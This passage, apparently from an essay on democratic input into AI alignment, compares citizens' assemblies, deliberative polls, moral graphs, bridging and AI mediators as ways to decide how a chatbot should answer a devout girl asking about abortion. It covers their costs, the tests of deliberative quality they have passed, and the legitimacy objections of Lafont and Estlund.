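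*The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction mathematically. It treats a panel's decision as an approximation of what the whole population would decide, and analyzes how large the panel has to be. In one model, each person's ideal policy is a point on a map, and the panel picks the point with the smallest total distance to its members' ideal points. The chance that this point lies far from the best one for the whole population falls exponentially as the panel grows, so each halving of that chance takes only a fixed number of extra members.

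Getting very close to the best decision takes a much larger panel. When a panel divides a budget among m projects, the number of members needed to keep the loss below ε grows roughly in proportion to m/ε², so halving the permitted loss takes about four times as many people. Neither result depends on the size of the population. Both assume that organizers draw the panel at random from everyone and that it finds a good decision for its own members, so real panels will need to be larger or accept more error. Still, the results are a good reason to use a jury to rule out bad answers for the girl, but not to make fine distinctions between good ones.

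### Cost per participant

Involve estimates that a British citizens' jury costs £60,000 to £200,000. Its *How much does a citizens' assembly cost?* puts the cost of an assembly of 50 to 250 people at £150,000 to £750,000. France has spent far more on its national conventions. The government told the Assemblée nationale that the 150-member climate convention cost €5.9 million, including €2.1 million for facilitation. A Sénat report put the cost of the end-of-life convention at €4.7 million. CESE, the state advisory body that ran that convention, lists 184 members and nine sessions.

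| Process | Total cost | Participants | Cost per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| British citizens' jury | £60,000–200,000 | 12–30 | About £5,000–6,700 |
| British citizens' assembly | £150,000–750,000 | 50–250 | About £3,000 |
| French climate convention | €5.9 million | 150 | About €39,000 |
| French end-of-life convention | €4.7 million | 184 | About €26,000 |

The British per-person figures are only a rough guide because they come from dividing the lowest cost by the smallest group and the highest cost by the largest. Juries appear to cost less in total but more per person, presumably because a convener has to prepare materials and find witnesses whether there are 18 participants or 180. Members' expenses, much of them for travel and accommodation, came to €1.5 million, or 32% of the end-of-life convention's budget.

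Published budgets can leave out much of what an assembly costs. New America's *Dollars for Democracy* (2025) reports that Fort Collins, Colorado, budgeted $150,000 for its assembly, but private money, help from non-profits and volunteered staff time brought its total value to nearly $500,000. A five-weekend assembly in Petaluma, California, cost $450,000, while DemNext mentions a small local assembly in Brazil that cost $26,000.

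Comparable figures for deliberative polls are scarce. Polls held by video still need vetted briefings, experts and enough people for a useful survey, but they save on travel, hotels and catering. Their cost per person should therefore be well below that of an in-person assembly, though how far below is a guess.

Online surveys cost far less than assemblies or juries. Disslbacher and colleagues paid each unselected volunteer €13 to complete the survey after the Austrian assembly, while a member who attended all six weekends received €7,200. One member's pay would therefore have covered about 550 survey responses, although these figures exclude staff and overheads. The Meaning Alignment Institute's planned international trial of the moral graph, at $50,000 for participants and computing, would also have cost less than the cheapest British jury.

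Language models can lower the cost of some of the work in between. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), an AI interviewer held more than 90 spoken interviews of 45 minutes each in two days. Participants could later listen to clips of people with different views. Those who listened trusted the process more, even though the decisions they saw went against their own preferences, but they didn't consistently become more willing to engage with people they disagreed with. AI representatives would be cheaper still, but they have the drawbacks described earlier. Either method can widen participation, but listening to a recording is a poor substitute for a conversation in which people can reply to each other.

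### Hours of participation and amount of training data

Cost per participant is a poor measure of what a developer gets for the money. In the moral graph trial, the median participant took 15 minutes, so 500 people took roughly 125 hours in total. Klingefjord and colleagues also report that the software used about 35,000 tokens (the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes) per person, or about 17.5 million in total. The trial produced 100 arrows, which works out at about 75 minutes of participants' time and 175,000 tokens per arrow.

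Snohomish County's assembly took more than 1,000 hours, according to New America, and approved 35 recommendations, which is about 29 hours for each. By this measure the moral graph was more than 20 times as productive. But an arrow rested on at most 15 brief judgments on average, while a recommendation needed 80% support after three weekends of discussion and could include conditions, exceptions and an appeals procedure. A developer would prefer arrows for broad coverage of many situations and a recommendation for a defensible rule on a single hard case.

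Both totals are far smaller than the preference datasets developers use for training. Meta collected more than a million human comparisons between pairs of answers for its Llama 2 models in 2023. If each comparison took one minute, the moral graph's 125 hours would have produced 7,500 of them. OpenAI's public study produced more, because ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons. About 1,000 people each ranked answers to between 5 and 20 prompts, which yields 30,000 to 120,000 comparisons, many of them about the same prompts.

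A reward model needs many comparisons because each one carries little information. When a participant picks one of two answers to the girl, the label doesn't record whether the participant liked its tone, its length or its respect for the girl's faith. The model can only learn which of these mattered from thousands of other choices, and it would learn almost nothing from a hundred.

A principle states the reason directly and applies to any number of conversations. Given the principle that a chatbot should help a user think through a decision without pressing her either way, a language model can compare answers to a hundred thousand different questions. That is why 75 principles were enough to train a model in Collective Constitutional AI.

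A moral graph can be expanded into many training examples in the same way. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest, as one option, writing a reply for every value that applies in a context, then ranking the replies by the values' positions in the graph. If a developer did this for 1,000 conversations per arrow, 100 arrows would produce 100,000 comparisons, but these would still contain only 100 public judgments. If 15 people drew one arrow the wrong way, the developer would copy their mistake into 1,000 training examples, whereas one person's mistake in a large set of independent labels affects only one comparison.

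General principles also leave more for the model to decide, as the previous section showed. A developer with a limited budget could therefore ask the public for a short list of principles, let a model produce most of the labels, and pay people to check only those where the principles conflict. The girl's question would be worth checking, unlike a request to fix a spelling mistake.

### Countries, languages and repeat consultations

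Most of these projects recruited Americans. Klingefjord and colleagues used only American participants because of cost. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people across 19 countries, an average of 53 per country, and a sample of that size has a margin of error of more than 13 percentage points. Such a study can find views that people share across countries, but it can't reliably measure how the countries differ.

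Statistical methods can't determine which public is the right one to sample, and that choice can matter more than sampling error. Muslims are about 1% of the American population but roughly a quarter of the world's, so a rule that the chatbot should suggest a pastor to any religious girl might pass easily in an American sample and fail in a global one. A sample of 1,000 people drawn in proportion to the world's population would include only about 40 Americans. A company might instead sample its users, which would favour richer countries, or give each country equal weight, which would favour small ones. It could also let answers vary by country, but then a girl in a country where most people reject abortion might get advice she would find oppressive.

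Deliberation is possible outside rich countries. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes deliberative polls in six middle-income countries, and Meta has held forums in Brazil and India. Each new language requires more translators, facilitators and local experts, and a values card or principle may change meaning slightly in translation. The cost could still be affordable for a large AI company. Nineteen assemblies at the bottom of Involve's price range would cost £2.85 million, less than France spent on its climate convention. A non-profit or small developer would find them much harder to afford.

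A convener also has to decide how long a result stays valid, since abortion law and chatbots' capabilities may change. The Austrian assembly offers some evidence on how long the effects of deliberation last. Eight months later, members still knew more about the distribution of wealth than the unselected volunteers did, and they still held more similar views on how to tax it. Only 56% of members completed the follow-up survey, so the effect may have faded among the others.

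Organizers can repeat a consultation with the same people. These participants need less briefing each time, but they become less typical of the public as they learn, and some leave. The panel in *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* needed seven replacements partway through, who received a day of briefing to catch up.

Another is a permanent assembly that replaces its members by lot, typically every six months or every year. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) looks for ways to represent large groups on every panel and smaller groups over time. Even simple random draws help represent smaller groups over time. A group that is 1% of the population has a 67% chance of having no member on any one panel of 40, but less than a 2% chance of having none on ten panels in a row. However, the group may still have no member when the decision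 that most affects it comes up.

New panels are a poor way to find out whether public opinion has changed. Between two separate random samples of 40 people, opinion could appear to shift by up to 22 points through chance alone, compared with 4.4 points between two samples of 1,002. A sensible schedule might therefore combine a cheap survey every few months with a new deliberation whenever the survey shows a large change, the law changes, or a new model can do something that earlier participants never considered.

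## How to tell whether refined judgments are better

Nobody has a list of correct answers to questions like the Christian girl's, so supporters of refinement need other evidence that it improves on raw opinion. Eight tests can provide some evidence, though a process could pass any of them and still produce a bad rule. Supporters can look at what participants know, how well they argue, whether their preferences fit a common order, and whether their policy choices match their values. They can also check whether participants still agree months later, whether outsiders and people on the losing side accept the result, whether independent panels reach the same result, and whether a model trained on it behaves better.

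### Knowledge of the facts

The simplest test is to quiz participants before and after the process. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) reports that participants' quiz scores rose by about 22 percentage points across six deliberative polls. In a poll on whether Australia should become a republic, for example, the average score rose from 52% to 76%.

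These are large gains for one weekend, but the convener usually writes both the briefing and the quiz. Suppose participants learned a great deal about the medical complications of abortion and nothing about those of pregnancy. Everything they learned could be true, and they could get full marks on a quiz about it, but they would be badly prepared to advise the girl.

### Quality of the discussion

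Researchers can also read transcripts and score what people said. The Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists developed for parliamentary debates, gives credit for justifying a position, respecting other people, engaging with opposing views and being constructive. The scores allow comparisons between discussions, but Bächtiger and Lindell point out in *"Benchmarking" Deliberative Quality across Sites* that research hasn't established which scores count as high or low.

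A group's discussion can also score well on the index without the group reasoning well. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reviews an experiment in which groups of five AI agents discussed topics from 12 real citizens' assemblies. An automated version of the index gave their discussions an average of 2.94 out of 4, while speakers in Europolis, a Europe-wide deliberative poll, averaged 2.98. But the agents had little to argue about and rarely defended incompatible positions, because their initial survey answers were only about a third as varied as those of human participants.

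The same thing could happen among people. Twelve devout members of one church could discuss the girl's question courteously, give reasons for everything they said, and never hear from anyone who had chosen an abortion.

### Voting cycles and single-peaked preferences

Majority votes on three or more options can form a cycle, as the arrows in a moral graph can, so that no option beats all the others. Suppose a panel made up of three equal-sized groups has to choose whether a chatbot answering the girl should leave out religion, ask whether she wants to talk about her faith, or suggest a pastor.

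| Group | Ranking before discussion | Ranking after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Secular | Leave out, ask, pastor | Leave out, ask, pastor |
| Moderate | Ask, pastor, leave out | Ask, pastor, leave out |
| Devout | Pastor, leave out, ask | Pastor, ask, leave out |

Before the discussion, two-thirds of the panel prefer leaving religion out to asking about it, two-thirds prefer asking to suggesting a pastor, and two-thirds prefer suggesting a pastor to leaving religion out. Whoever sets the order of votes can therefore make any of the three options win. If the panel votes on the first two options and then compares the winner with the third, suggesting a pastor wins. If it starts with the last two, leaving religion out wins.

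The devout group may have thought that a chatbot would trivialize faith by raising it without sending the girl to anyone qualified. During the discussion, they come to see asking as a step towards what they want and now rank it second. Asking then beats each of the other options by two to one, which removes the cycle even though nobody has changed their first choice.

The new rankings are single-peaked. This means the options can be placed on a line, here from least to most religious guidance, so that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. When everyone's preferences fit the same line, the middle voter's favourite beats or ties with every other option. List and colleagues describe one way of reaching single-peaked preferences as meta-agreement, in which people agree on what the disagreement is about without agreeing on what to do.

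Real preferences rarely all fit one line, so List and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fit a single line. In the example, this share rises from two-thirds, the minimum for three options without ties, to 1. Across 13 issues in nine deliberative polls, it rose by an average of 0.10. The biggest increase, from 0.52 to 0.80, was on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share property-tax revenue.

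People's first choices became more concentrated on only four of the 13 issues, so participants weren't simply converging on one answer. The improvement was larger among people who finished with more knowledge (0.15) than among those who finished with less (0.05). This suggests that learning contributed, although knowledgeable people may differ from others in many ways.

The evidence is weaker for a question like the girl's. The three most familiar issues, the British monarchy, Australia's head of state and New Haven's airport, showed no improvement on average. List and colleagues think people had already heard so much about these issues that a weekend of deliberation added little. Abortion is at least as familiar. Even before deliberation, each of the 13 issues had an option that beat or tied with every other option, so the polls reduced the risk of a cycle that leaves no winner but did not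 remove an actual one.

A convener could also produce tidy preferences by describing the problem badly. If the briefing presents the girl's case only as a choice between more and less religion, participants may settle on the middle option and overlook whether a pastor would tell her parents. List and colleagues mention that people can also reach tidy preferences without much thought, by copying the rankings of politicians they identify with.

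### The Deliberative Reason Index

People sometimes support policies that don't fit their own values and beliefs. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, look for this by comparing participants with one another. Each person rates roughly 20 to 40 statements about the issue and ranks a handful of policies. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate how similar the ratings are and how similar the rankings are, using correlations that run from −1 to 1. Two people who see the issue alike should rank the policies alike, and two who see it differently should rank them differently to the same degree. In the version that Flechtner uses, the Deliberative Reason Index is

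DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations)

Here is an invented group of three.

| Pair | Similarity of values and beliefs | Similarity of policy rankings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Beth | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Ana and Carl | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| Beth and Carl | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

The average gap is 0.3, so the index is 0.4. Beth and Carl disagree about nearly everything but have a gap of zero, because they disagree about policy exactly as much as they disagree about values. Ana and Carl lower the score because they have slightly similar values but want nearly opposite policies. If discussion reduced their gap to 0.2, the index would rise to 0.8, even if no two people agreed on a policy.

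Niemeyer and colleagues found that the index rose in 16 of 19 forums, nearly all of them minipublics. In the most striking case, the score of 12 jurors in Queensland rose from −0.07 to 0.49 as they considered a road through the Daintree rainforest. They had agreed about many of the underlying considerations from the start, but misleading political claims had divided them over what to do. In a Swedish study, both deliberating groups improved, but a control group that only took the surveys did not. Across the forums, the most useful design feature was group building, such as having participants write their own rules for the discussion, while longer forums did no better than shorter ones.

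A higher index score might only show that participants conformed or adopted an expert's view of the issue. Niemeyer and colleagues reply that people answer the surveys in private, and that pressure to agree only on a policy would lower the score. They also found that pairs who continued to disagree became more consistent. Experts could raise the score by persuading everyone to adopt one framework, but the researchers think this is unlikely when participants hear advocates from several sides. This is a good defence of well-run forums, but it means the index is trustworthy only if someone has already vetted the experts and advocates.

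The index is designed not to measure whether a conclusion is good. A group whose members consistently translated contempt for Muslims into policies against them would score well. A group's score can also rise because members leave. In one forum on climate change, the index rose after the strongest sceptics left because they realized that their views wouldn't prevail.

Flechtner's AI agents did poorly on this test. With detailed instructions on how to deliberate, they raised the index by about 0.03, compared with 0.10 for people in the real assemblies. They did best on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and their scores fell on ethically contested topics such as begging in Uppsala. In a small follow-up, Flechtner gave the agents profiles based on real participants. The agents' starting views were then more varied than those of humans, but discussion still didn't raise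 the index. The experiment's models included GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Developers have since released stronger models, so the result may not hold for current ones.

Flechtner also thinks the index could settle a doubt about the Habermas Machine. Participants liked its statements, but that might be because the AI found wording everybody could tolerate, without anyone understanding the others better. Giving participants the survey before and after mediation would help show whether their understanding improved. The main obstacle is writing a new survey for each topic, which traditionally requires lengthy interviews and a large analysis of media coverage, according to *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025).

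### Moral dilemmas and later endorsement

Participants may accept an answer in a group and abandon it once they are alone. Experiments on moral dilemmas show how groups reach agreement and give some reason to worry that the agreement may not last.

*Reaching consensus in polarized moral debates* (Navajas et al., 2019) reports the largest of these experiments, with 3,288 people in live audiences in one study and 582 in another. Participants rated how acceptable controversial actions were, such as an abortion after 20 weeks of pregnancy, from 0 to 10. They then formed groups of three and tried to agree on a rating. The groups that succeeded often contained people with extreme but unconfident opinions and one person who was confident in a moderate opinion. These confident moderates had the most influence on the group's rating and seemed to act as mediators.

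Such people are fairly unusual, because participants with moderate ratings were typically less confident than those with extreme ones. Whether a small group agrees may therefore depend on who is in it. Agreement on a 5 also doesn't show that 5 is a better answer than 0 or 10. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that groups' agreed answers to factual questions were more accurate, on average, than individuals' answers before discussion. They could check those answers against known facts, which nobody can do for ratings of the abortion scenario.

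Other researchers have studied whether discussion makes people more utilitarian, meaning more willing to break a moral rule when this produces the most benefit overall, for example by killing one person to save several. In *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022) had people judge dilemmas alone, then in groups of four or five, then alone again. The groups' answers were more utilitarian than those their members gave privately before and afterwards, so the members apparently hadn't been convinced by what they had agreed to. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* attributes this tendency to groups being more sensitive to consequences, and finds no evidence that they care less about moral rules.

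Discussion doesn't always have this effect. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, 119 people from what the researchers call an interdependent culture gave utilitarian answers 52.9% of the time when they relied on intuition, 43.7% after thinking and 37.0% after a group discussion. The effect may depend on culture or on the choice of dilemmas. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) finds that groups of language models, like the groups in Keshmirian and colleagues' experiment, accept more harm for a greater benefit, but for different reasons. In some models, these include reduced sensitivity to moral norms. That would matter if AI representatives decided such questions for people. Nobody can call a change in either direction an improvement without first deciding how much consequences should count.

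Conformity probably explains some of what happens in groups. In *Online Moral Conformity*, participants joined a video meeting and answered moral dilemmas aloud after four actors instructed to give unpopular answers. People in this position tend to go along with the group, according to the review of such experiments in *Moral conformity in a digital world*. However, the review also describes evidence that people conform to a majority that upholds moral rules but not to one that favours the best consequences. If so, majority pressure is unlikely to explain why some groups are more utilitarian. *"Me" versus "We" in moral dilemmas* (2020) likewise finds that minorities in a group influence how utilitarian it becomes, while majorities have no significant effect.

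Conveners should ask participants for their opinions in private, and ask again months later. The Austrian assembly on wealth did well on this test, since its members' views on taxes were still unusually similar eight months later. Researchers also need a comparison group, because people's answers to moral dilemmas often change within days anyway. Participants in the moral graph trial reported their satisfaction with the process soon after it ended, which can't show whether they would still endorse the values later.

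A bad process can pass this test too. People who have publicly defended a recommendation may stick to it to avoid looking foolish, and people who learned about an issue from one biased briefing may never hear anything that changes their minds.

### Outsiders and losers

Most users of a chatbot will have had no part in deciding how it behaves, and some will dislike the decision. Political scientists call it losers' consent when people who didn't get their way still accept the result as legitimate. The recorded interviews that Fulay and colleagues collected seem to encourage this, since people who explored them saw decisions they disliked as more legitimate.

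That result is encouraging for anyone trying to reduce conflict, but the decisions themselves were no better. A developer could use the same recordings to win acceptance for a rule that harms devout users, if the speakers were sympathetic.

Bridging has a mixed record among outsiders. Readers from both parties preferred the Community Notes it selected, but the public felt less well represented by a Polis summary than by one from a rival method. In the girl's case, a developer could describe the proposed rule and its origins to devout and secular people who had no part in writing it, then ask both groups whether they could accept it.

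### Agreement between independent panels

If several panels hear different experts and still write the same rule, no single set of experts could have determined the result. Conveners could also vary the order of the questions, the facilitators and the briefing. This is one of the most demanding tests, and the available evidence only comes close to it.

The two British juries on AI explanations heard the same witnesses and agreed about medicine but not about recruitment. Six Texas electricity companies held separate deliberative polls on how to meet demand, but they served different customers and didn't all offer the same options. In the New Haven poll, half the participants discussed the airport first and the other half discussed tax revenue first. Preferences on revenue became more single-peaked in both halves, mostly around the time each half discussed it. The improvement therefore occurred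 with both topic orders, but this result concerns the pattern of preferences, not which policy people chose.

The separate groups that Tessler and colleagues studied shifted in the same direction on some questions, but they all had the same AI mediator.

Panels from the same society can share its mistakes even if they have nothing else in common. Ten independent British juries in 1950 would probably have agreed that homosexuality was immoral, no matter which doctors and clergymen they heard from.

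### Conduct of the trained model

Since a developer ultimately cares about what the model does, the most direct test is a blind comparison between a model trained on refined judgments and one trained on raw opinion. Nobody seems to have run this test. Collective Constitutional AI instead compared a model trained on the public's principles with one trained on Anthropic's, and the public's model was less biased but no more helpful.

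The choice of judges can also affect the result. Lay raters who judge the replies at a glance would be using raw opinion to decide whether refined opinion is better. Using ethicists would give experts the final say, and the original participants would be judging their own work. A sensible compromise would be to use all three groups and see whether they agree. Judges may still reward a reply for being warm or fluent, so a model could pass by sounding kind to the girl while leaving out something she needs to know.

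### Fair procedures and moral truth

How much each test matters depends on what makes a moral judgment right. On a procedural view, a fair process makes its result right, or at least right enough to act on. If two people have an equal claim to the last seat on a bus and toss a coin for it, the winner should get the seat because the toss was fair. Revel and Pénigaud hold a related view, that the will of the public doesn't exist independently of the procedures that represent it. They would ask whether people recognize themselves in the result (the mirror criterion) and whether the process led people to reflect on their aspirations among conflicting values (the reflective criterion).

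On a truth-tracking view, some replies to the girl are better than others whatever anyone thinks of them, and a good process tends to find the better ones. The classic argument that groups can do this is Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. The theorem helps only if people are more often right than wrong, and nobody can check that for moral questions without an independent way to know the right answers, which nobody has. Discussion also makes errors less independent, though it may make each person more likely to be right.

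A proceduralist can accept the tests of discussion quality and losers' consent with little change, since they measure whether people received a fair hearing and can live with the outcome. Single-peaked preferences also matter to a proceduralist because they stop whoever sets the agenda from choosing the winner. Knowledge matters because people need to understand what they are deciding, and later endorsement matters because it suggests nobody tricked them. But two fair panels may reach different conclusions, just as two fair coin tosses may, so disagreement between them needn't count against either. The trained model only has to follow the result faithfully.

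Someone who believes in moral truth will care much more about agreement between independent panels, just as a detective prefers witnesses who haven't spoken to each other. Knowledge and consistency also count, because false beliefs lead to bad advice and contradictory beliefs can't all be true. Blind judgments of the model count if the judges are good at recognizing moral quality. Popularity and the absence of voting cycles are weak evidence on this view, since a compromise that everyone accepts can still be wrong.

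Niemeyer and colleagues take a middle position. They want more than good manners and fair rules, but they object that most truth-tracking accounts require an outside judgment of what a good outcome is. Their index does not require that judgment, so someone who thinks the girl's question has a right answer will regard a high score as necessary at best for reaching it.

### How the designs score

In the table, "not tested" means that none of the trials described so far included the test. Some of these designs are decades old and may have passed or failed the test elsewhere. Correction of individual judgments has no column because none of its trials applied any of the eight tests to corrected judgments.

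| Test | Deliberative poll | Citizens' jury or assembly | Moral graph | Bridging | AI mediators and representatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Passed | Passed | Not tested | Passed by readers of Community Notes | Not tested |
| Quality of discussion | Tested, but no pass mark | Not tested | No discussion | No discussion | AI agents matched humans |
| Single-peaked preferences | Passed on less familiar issues, failed on familiar ones | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
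| Deliberative Reason Index | Not tested | Passed in most forums | Not tested | Not tested | AI agents failed |
| Endorsement months later | Not tested | Passed in Austria | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Outsiders and losers | Not tested | Not tested | Passed among participants | Mixed | Not tested |
| Independent panels | Not tested | Mixed, with the same witnesses | Not tested | Not tested | Mixed, with the same mediator |
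| Conduct of the model | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Mixed | Not tested |

The moral graph's pass depends on the ambiguous figure for how many participants called their value's position fair. Both results for AI agents come from groups with no humans in them, so they are evidence about AI representatives but offer little evidence about a mediator that works with people. Citizens' juries and assemblies have the best record overall, but none of the processes that passed had to decide how a chatbot should answer someone like the girl.

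## Accountability to the public and dependence on experts

A panel that learns the facts and reasons well can still make rules for millions of people who had no part in its discussion. If everyone takes part, most participants will know little about the question. Fishkin (2020), in *Cristina Lafont's Challenge to Deliberative Minipublics*, treats this conflict as part of a trilemma between political equality, deliberation and mass participation. He argues that familiar institutions can usually provide any two of these only at the expense of the third.

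When a randomly chosen group deliberates, everyone has an equal chance of being included, but very few people take part. Public meetings let anyone deliberate, but the people who come are not typical of the public. A referendum counts millions of votes equally, but each vote is so unlikely to change the result that voters have little reason to study the issue.

| Design | Political equality | Deliberation | Mass participation |
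|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative poll | Roughly, through sampling | Yes | No |
| Citizens' jury or assembly | Roughly, through sampling | Yes | No |
| Correction of individual judgments | Possible with a representative sample | Private reflection only | No |
| Moral graph | Roughly, through sampling | Brief, with a chatbot | Possible but untried |
| Bridging | No, if groups differ in size | Little or none | Yes, in open consultations |
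| AI mediators | Roughly, through sampling | In writing | Possible but untried |
| AI representatives | Only if all agents are equally capable | By the agents | Possible but untried |

Bridging is designed to give each vote from a small group more weight than one from a large group. This unequal counting may be justified as a way to protect a minority.

AI representatives seem to offer political equality, mass participation and deliberation together, since everyone could have an agent and the agents could deliberate. But Fishkin values mass participation because it makes people active deliberators and stands in for a kind of universal consent, and a person whose agent deliberates for them is closer to a spectator.

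Fishkin's solution is Deliberation Day, which he and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004. On a national holiday, the government would pay everyone to attend local gatherings of about 500 people, who would talk in groups of about a dozen and question competing experts. Automated moderators could now run the groups online more cheaply. Fishkin says only collective political will is missing, but that is a large obstacle. Paying 100 million people $100 each would cost $10 billion, and AI developers face new questions every few months. For now, these designs will leave most people out, so it matters whether those people have reason to accept the results.

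### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks they often don't. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, criticizes proposals to let minipublics make decisions without the wider public's approval. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who make a rule for others owe them reasons they can accept, so that they can endorse the rule as their own instead of merely obeying it.
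2. A minipublic can claim to speak for the public because its members, drawn by lot, start with roughly the same range of opinions as everyone else.
3. Deliberation changes those opinions. That is the point of it, but afterwards the members no longer think as the public does.
4. Supporters say that the majority's new opinion is what the public would think if everyone had deliberated. But members who heard the same evidence still disagree, so an outsider can't tell which side she would have joined.
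5. An outsider who accepts the majority's decision anyway is deferring blindly.

*Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont, 2020) defines deference as blind when a person has no reason to expect the decision to match the one she would make with the relevant information. Ignorance of the subject doesn't by itself make deference blind. A voter who knows nothing about pensions may still have good reason to expect a party that shares her values to choose a policy she would endorse.

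One of Lafont's examples is close to the Christian girl's question. Someone who trusts Planned Parenthood on women's health can't also trust the opposite recommendations of the Pro-Life Action League. A representative panel would include people who agree with each organization, so a devout outsider has no reason to trust the panel's majority until she knows which side that majority took.

Supporters could defend the panel as making better decisions, without claiming that it speaks for the public. Lafont replies that it would then be a remarkable coincidence if resembling the public always produced the best panel. A developer might get better advice for the girl by excluding people with fixed opinions, inviting some foreigners or hiring experienced counsellors, which would make the panel one more group of experts.

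### Reasons, lotteries, advice and referendums

Fishkin replies that outsiders needn't follow a panel blindly if they can see why its members changed their minds. In a 2011 deliberative poll in Japan, support for privatizing the pension system fell from 69% to 29% because participants did not want to bear the investment risk themselves. Anyone can understand that reason without having attended. The government also had to choose some policy, and Fishkin thinks following the first survey would have been as odd as convicting a defendant on a vote jurors took before the trial.

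Lafont answers that a citizen who reads the panel's reasons and accepts them is trusting her own judgment rather than the panel's. That is true, but a panel that helps people reach their own conclusions is still useful. Publishing reasons doesn't help with citizens who read them and still disagree, or with the many who never read them.

Hélène Landemore, who has proposed a global assembly on the pace of AI development, defends selection by lot as a way to open decisions to people outside the political class. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Landemore (2026) discusses why elected officials, technical experts and companies should not be the only ones to decide what AI is for. Lee (2024), in *Empowered Mini-Publics*, draws on her work to answer Lafont, arguing that members of a minipublic don't become an elite, because they soon return to ordinary life and everyone else had the same chance of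 selection. They can also account for their decisions in public, as ancient Athens required of officials chosen by lot.

This is a good answer to the fear of a new ruling class, but Lafont's argument depends only on the members' opinions having changed. An equal chance of selection also means little for a popular chatbot. If a company drew 1,000 people from 500 million users, each user would have a one-in-500,000 chance. Athenians could also remove an official by a vote of no confidence, but nobody can remove a panel that has already disbanded.

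A more modest proposal is to treat minipublics as trusted advisers. The political scientists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren suggest that citizens without time to study an issue could vote as a panel recommends. Lafont imagines a measure that would have won 65% in a referendum but gets 80% because people without an opinion copy the panel. The extra votes make the measure's opponents look like a much smaller minority than they are.

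Bächtiger and Goldberg, in *Towards a More Robust, but Limited and Contingent Defence*, recommend using the panel's advice more selectively. Voters who already agree with the panel can vote as they intended, but those who are unsure or disagree with it should look at the arguments. If the panel was split 52 to 48, everyone should look at them. Lafont finds this plausible and says it involves no blind deference.

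This seems the best of the replies, and organizers could strengthen it by publishing the votes broken down by members' initial opinions. If nine of twelve devout members came to support a rule for the girl's case, a devout outsider would have some reason to think they would have supported it too. Twelve people are weak evidence, but the outsider's deference would no longer be blind in Lafont's sense.

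Governments can also hold a referendum after an assembly. Ireland did so in 2018, when voters removed a constitutional ban on abortion that a citizens' assembly had recommended changing. A referendum gives everyone a vote, but as Lafont acknowledges, people who haven't followed the assembly will vote on raw opinion, which may cancel the benefit of deliberating.

A company may struggle to get people to vote. Between 2009 and 2012, Facebook let its users vote on policy changes and promised to obey the result if 30% of them took part. In the last vote, on whether to abolish voting, fewer than 1% took part.

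Lafont's argument is weaker when applied to chatbots. She is concerned with laws, which people have to obey, while the girl can ignore a chatbot or try another. Lafont also compares minipublics with citizens deciding for themselves, but if a developer doesn't consult a panel, its own staff will decide. She grants that minipublics are more representative than judges, experts or officials, and would presumably agree that they are more representative than a developer's employees.

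So her argument gives developers little reason to avoid panels, but good reason not to claim that "the public" chose their rules. It also suggests another use for a panel's results, which Lafont calls contestatory. If informed members move towards a minority's view, the minority can cite that shift when asking everyone else to reconsider.

### Expertise without authority

Participants in most of these designs depend on people who know more than they do. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others, and that some people know more than others about which are better, but he denies that such knowledge gives anyone a right to rule. He calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor knows more than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.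 Most people have never consented to their government's authority, so that authority needs another basis, which expertise alone doesn't supply.

Knowing best may not entitle experts to rule people who haven't consented. In Cato Unbound (2006), an online magazine, Estlund considers the idea that economists should get extra votes because they know best. He argues that their knowledge can't justify this power to everyone if some reasonable citizens could doubt the benefits of the economists' education. He doesn't claim that there are strong reasons for such doubts.

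*Estlund on Epistocracy* objects that this argument doesn't block every form of expert rule, though it agrees that greater expertise doesn't necessarily warrant greater authority. The argument still seems strong for the girl's question, because people who agree that a bioethicist knows the literature can reasonably doubt that she knows what a devout teenager ought to do.

Experts can still write briefings. They remain advisers rather than decision-makers as long as participants can check their advice and reject it. But whoever writes a briefing also decides what to leave out, and participants can't reject an omission they don't know about. Letting participants ask for more evidence, and having people with opposing views write the briefing together, would bring the experts' role closer to giving advice.

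Estlund's argument also applies to expertise that comes from experience. In the moral graph trial, "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among participants who had considered an abortion, and it rose in the ranking. Their experience doesn't entitle them to set the rule, and the graph doesn't depend on any such entitlement, because a value rises only if other participants judge it wiser. This is a little like a patient deciding to trust a doctor.

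However, each patient consents only for herself, while the graph applies some participants' judgments to everyone. A user who considers "Informed Autonomy" and rejects it has not consented to its use. Its high rank is a good reason for a developer to take the value seriously, but imposing it on that user needs a further argument, for example that the model needs some default behavior and she can override it.

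### Control of the agenda

A convener with no experts would still have a great deal of power, because it chooses the question and the options. In the earlier example of a panel with secular, moderate and devout groups, asking the girl whether she wants to talk about her faith beat both alternatives after discussion, whatever the order of votes. If the convener left that option off the ballot, the panel would have to choose between suggesting a pastor and leaving religion out, and suggesting a pastor would win by two to one. Two-thirds of the panel would have preferred the missing option to the winner, even though everyone voted sincerely and the votes were counted correctly.

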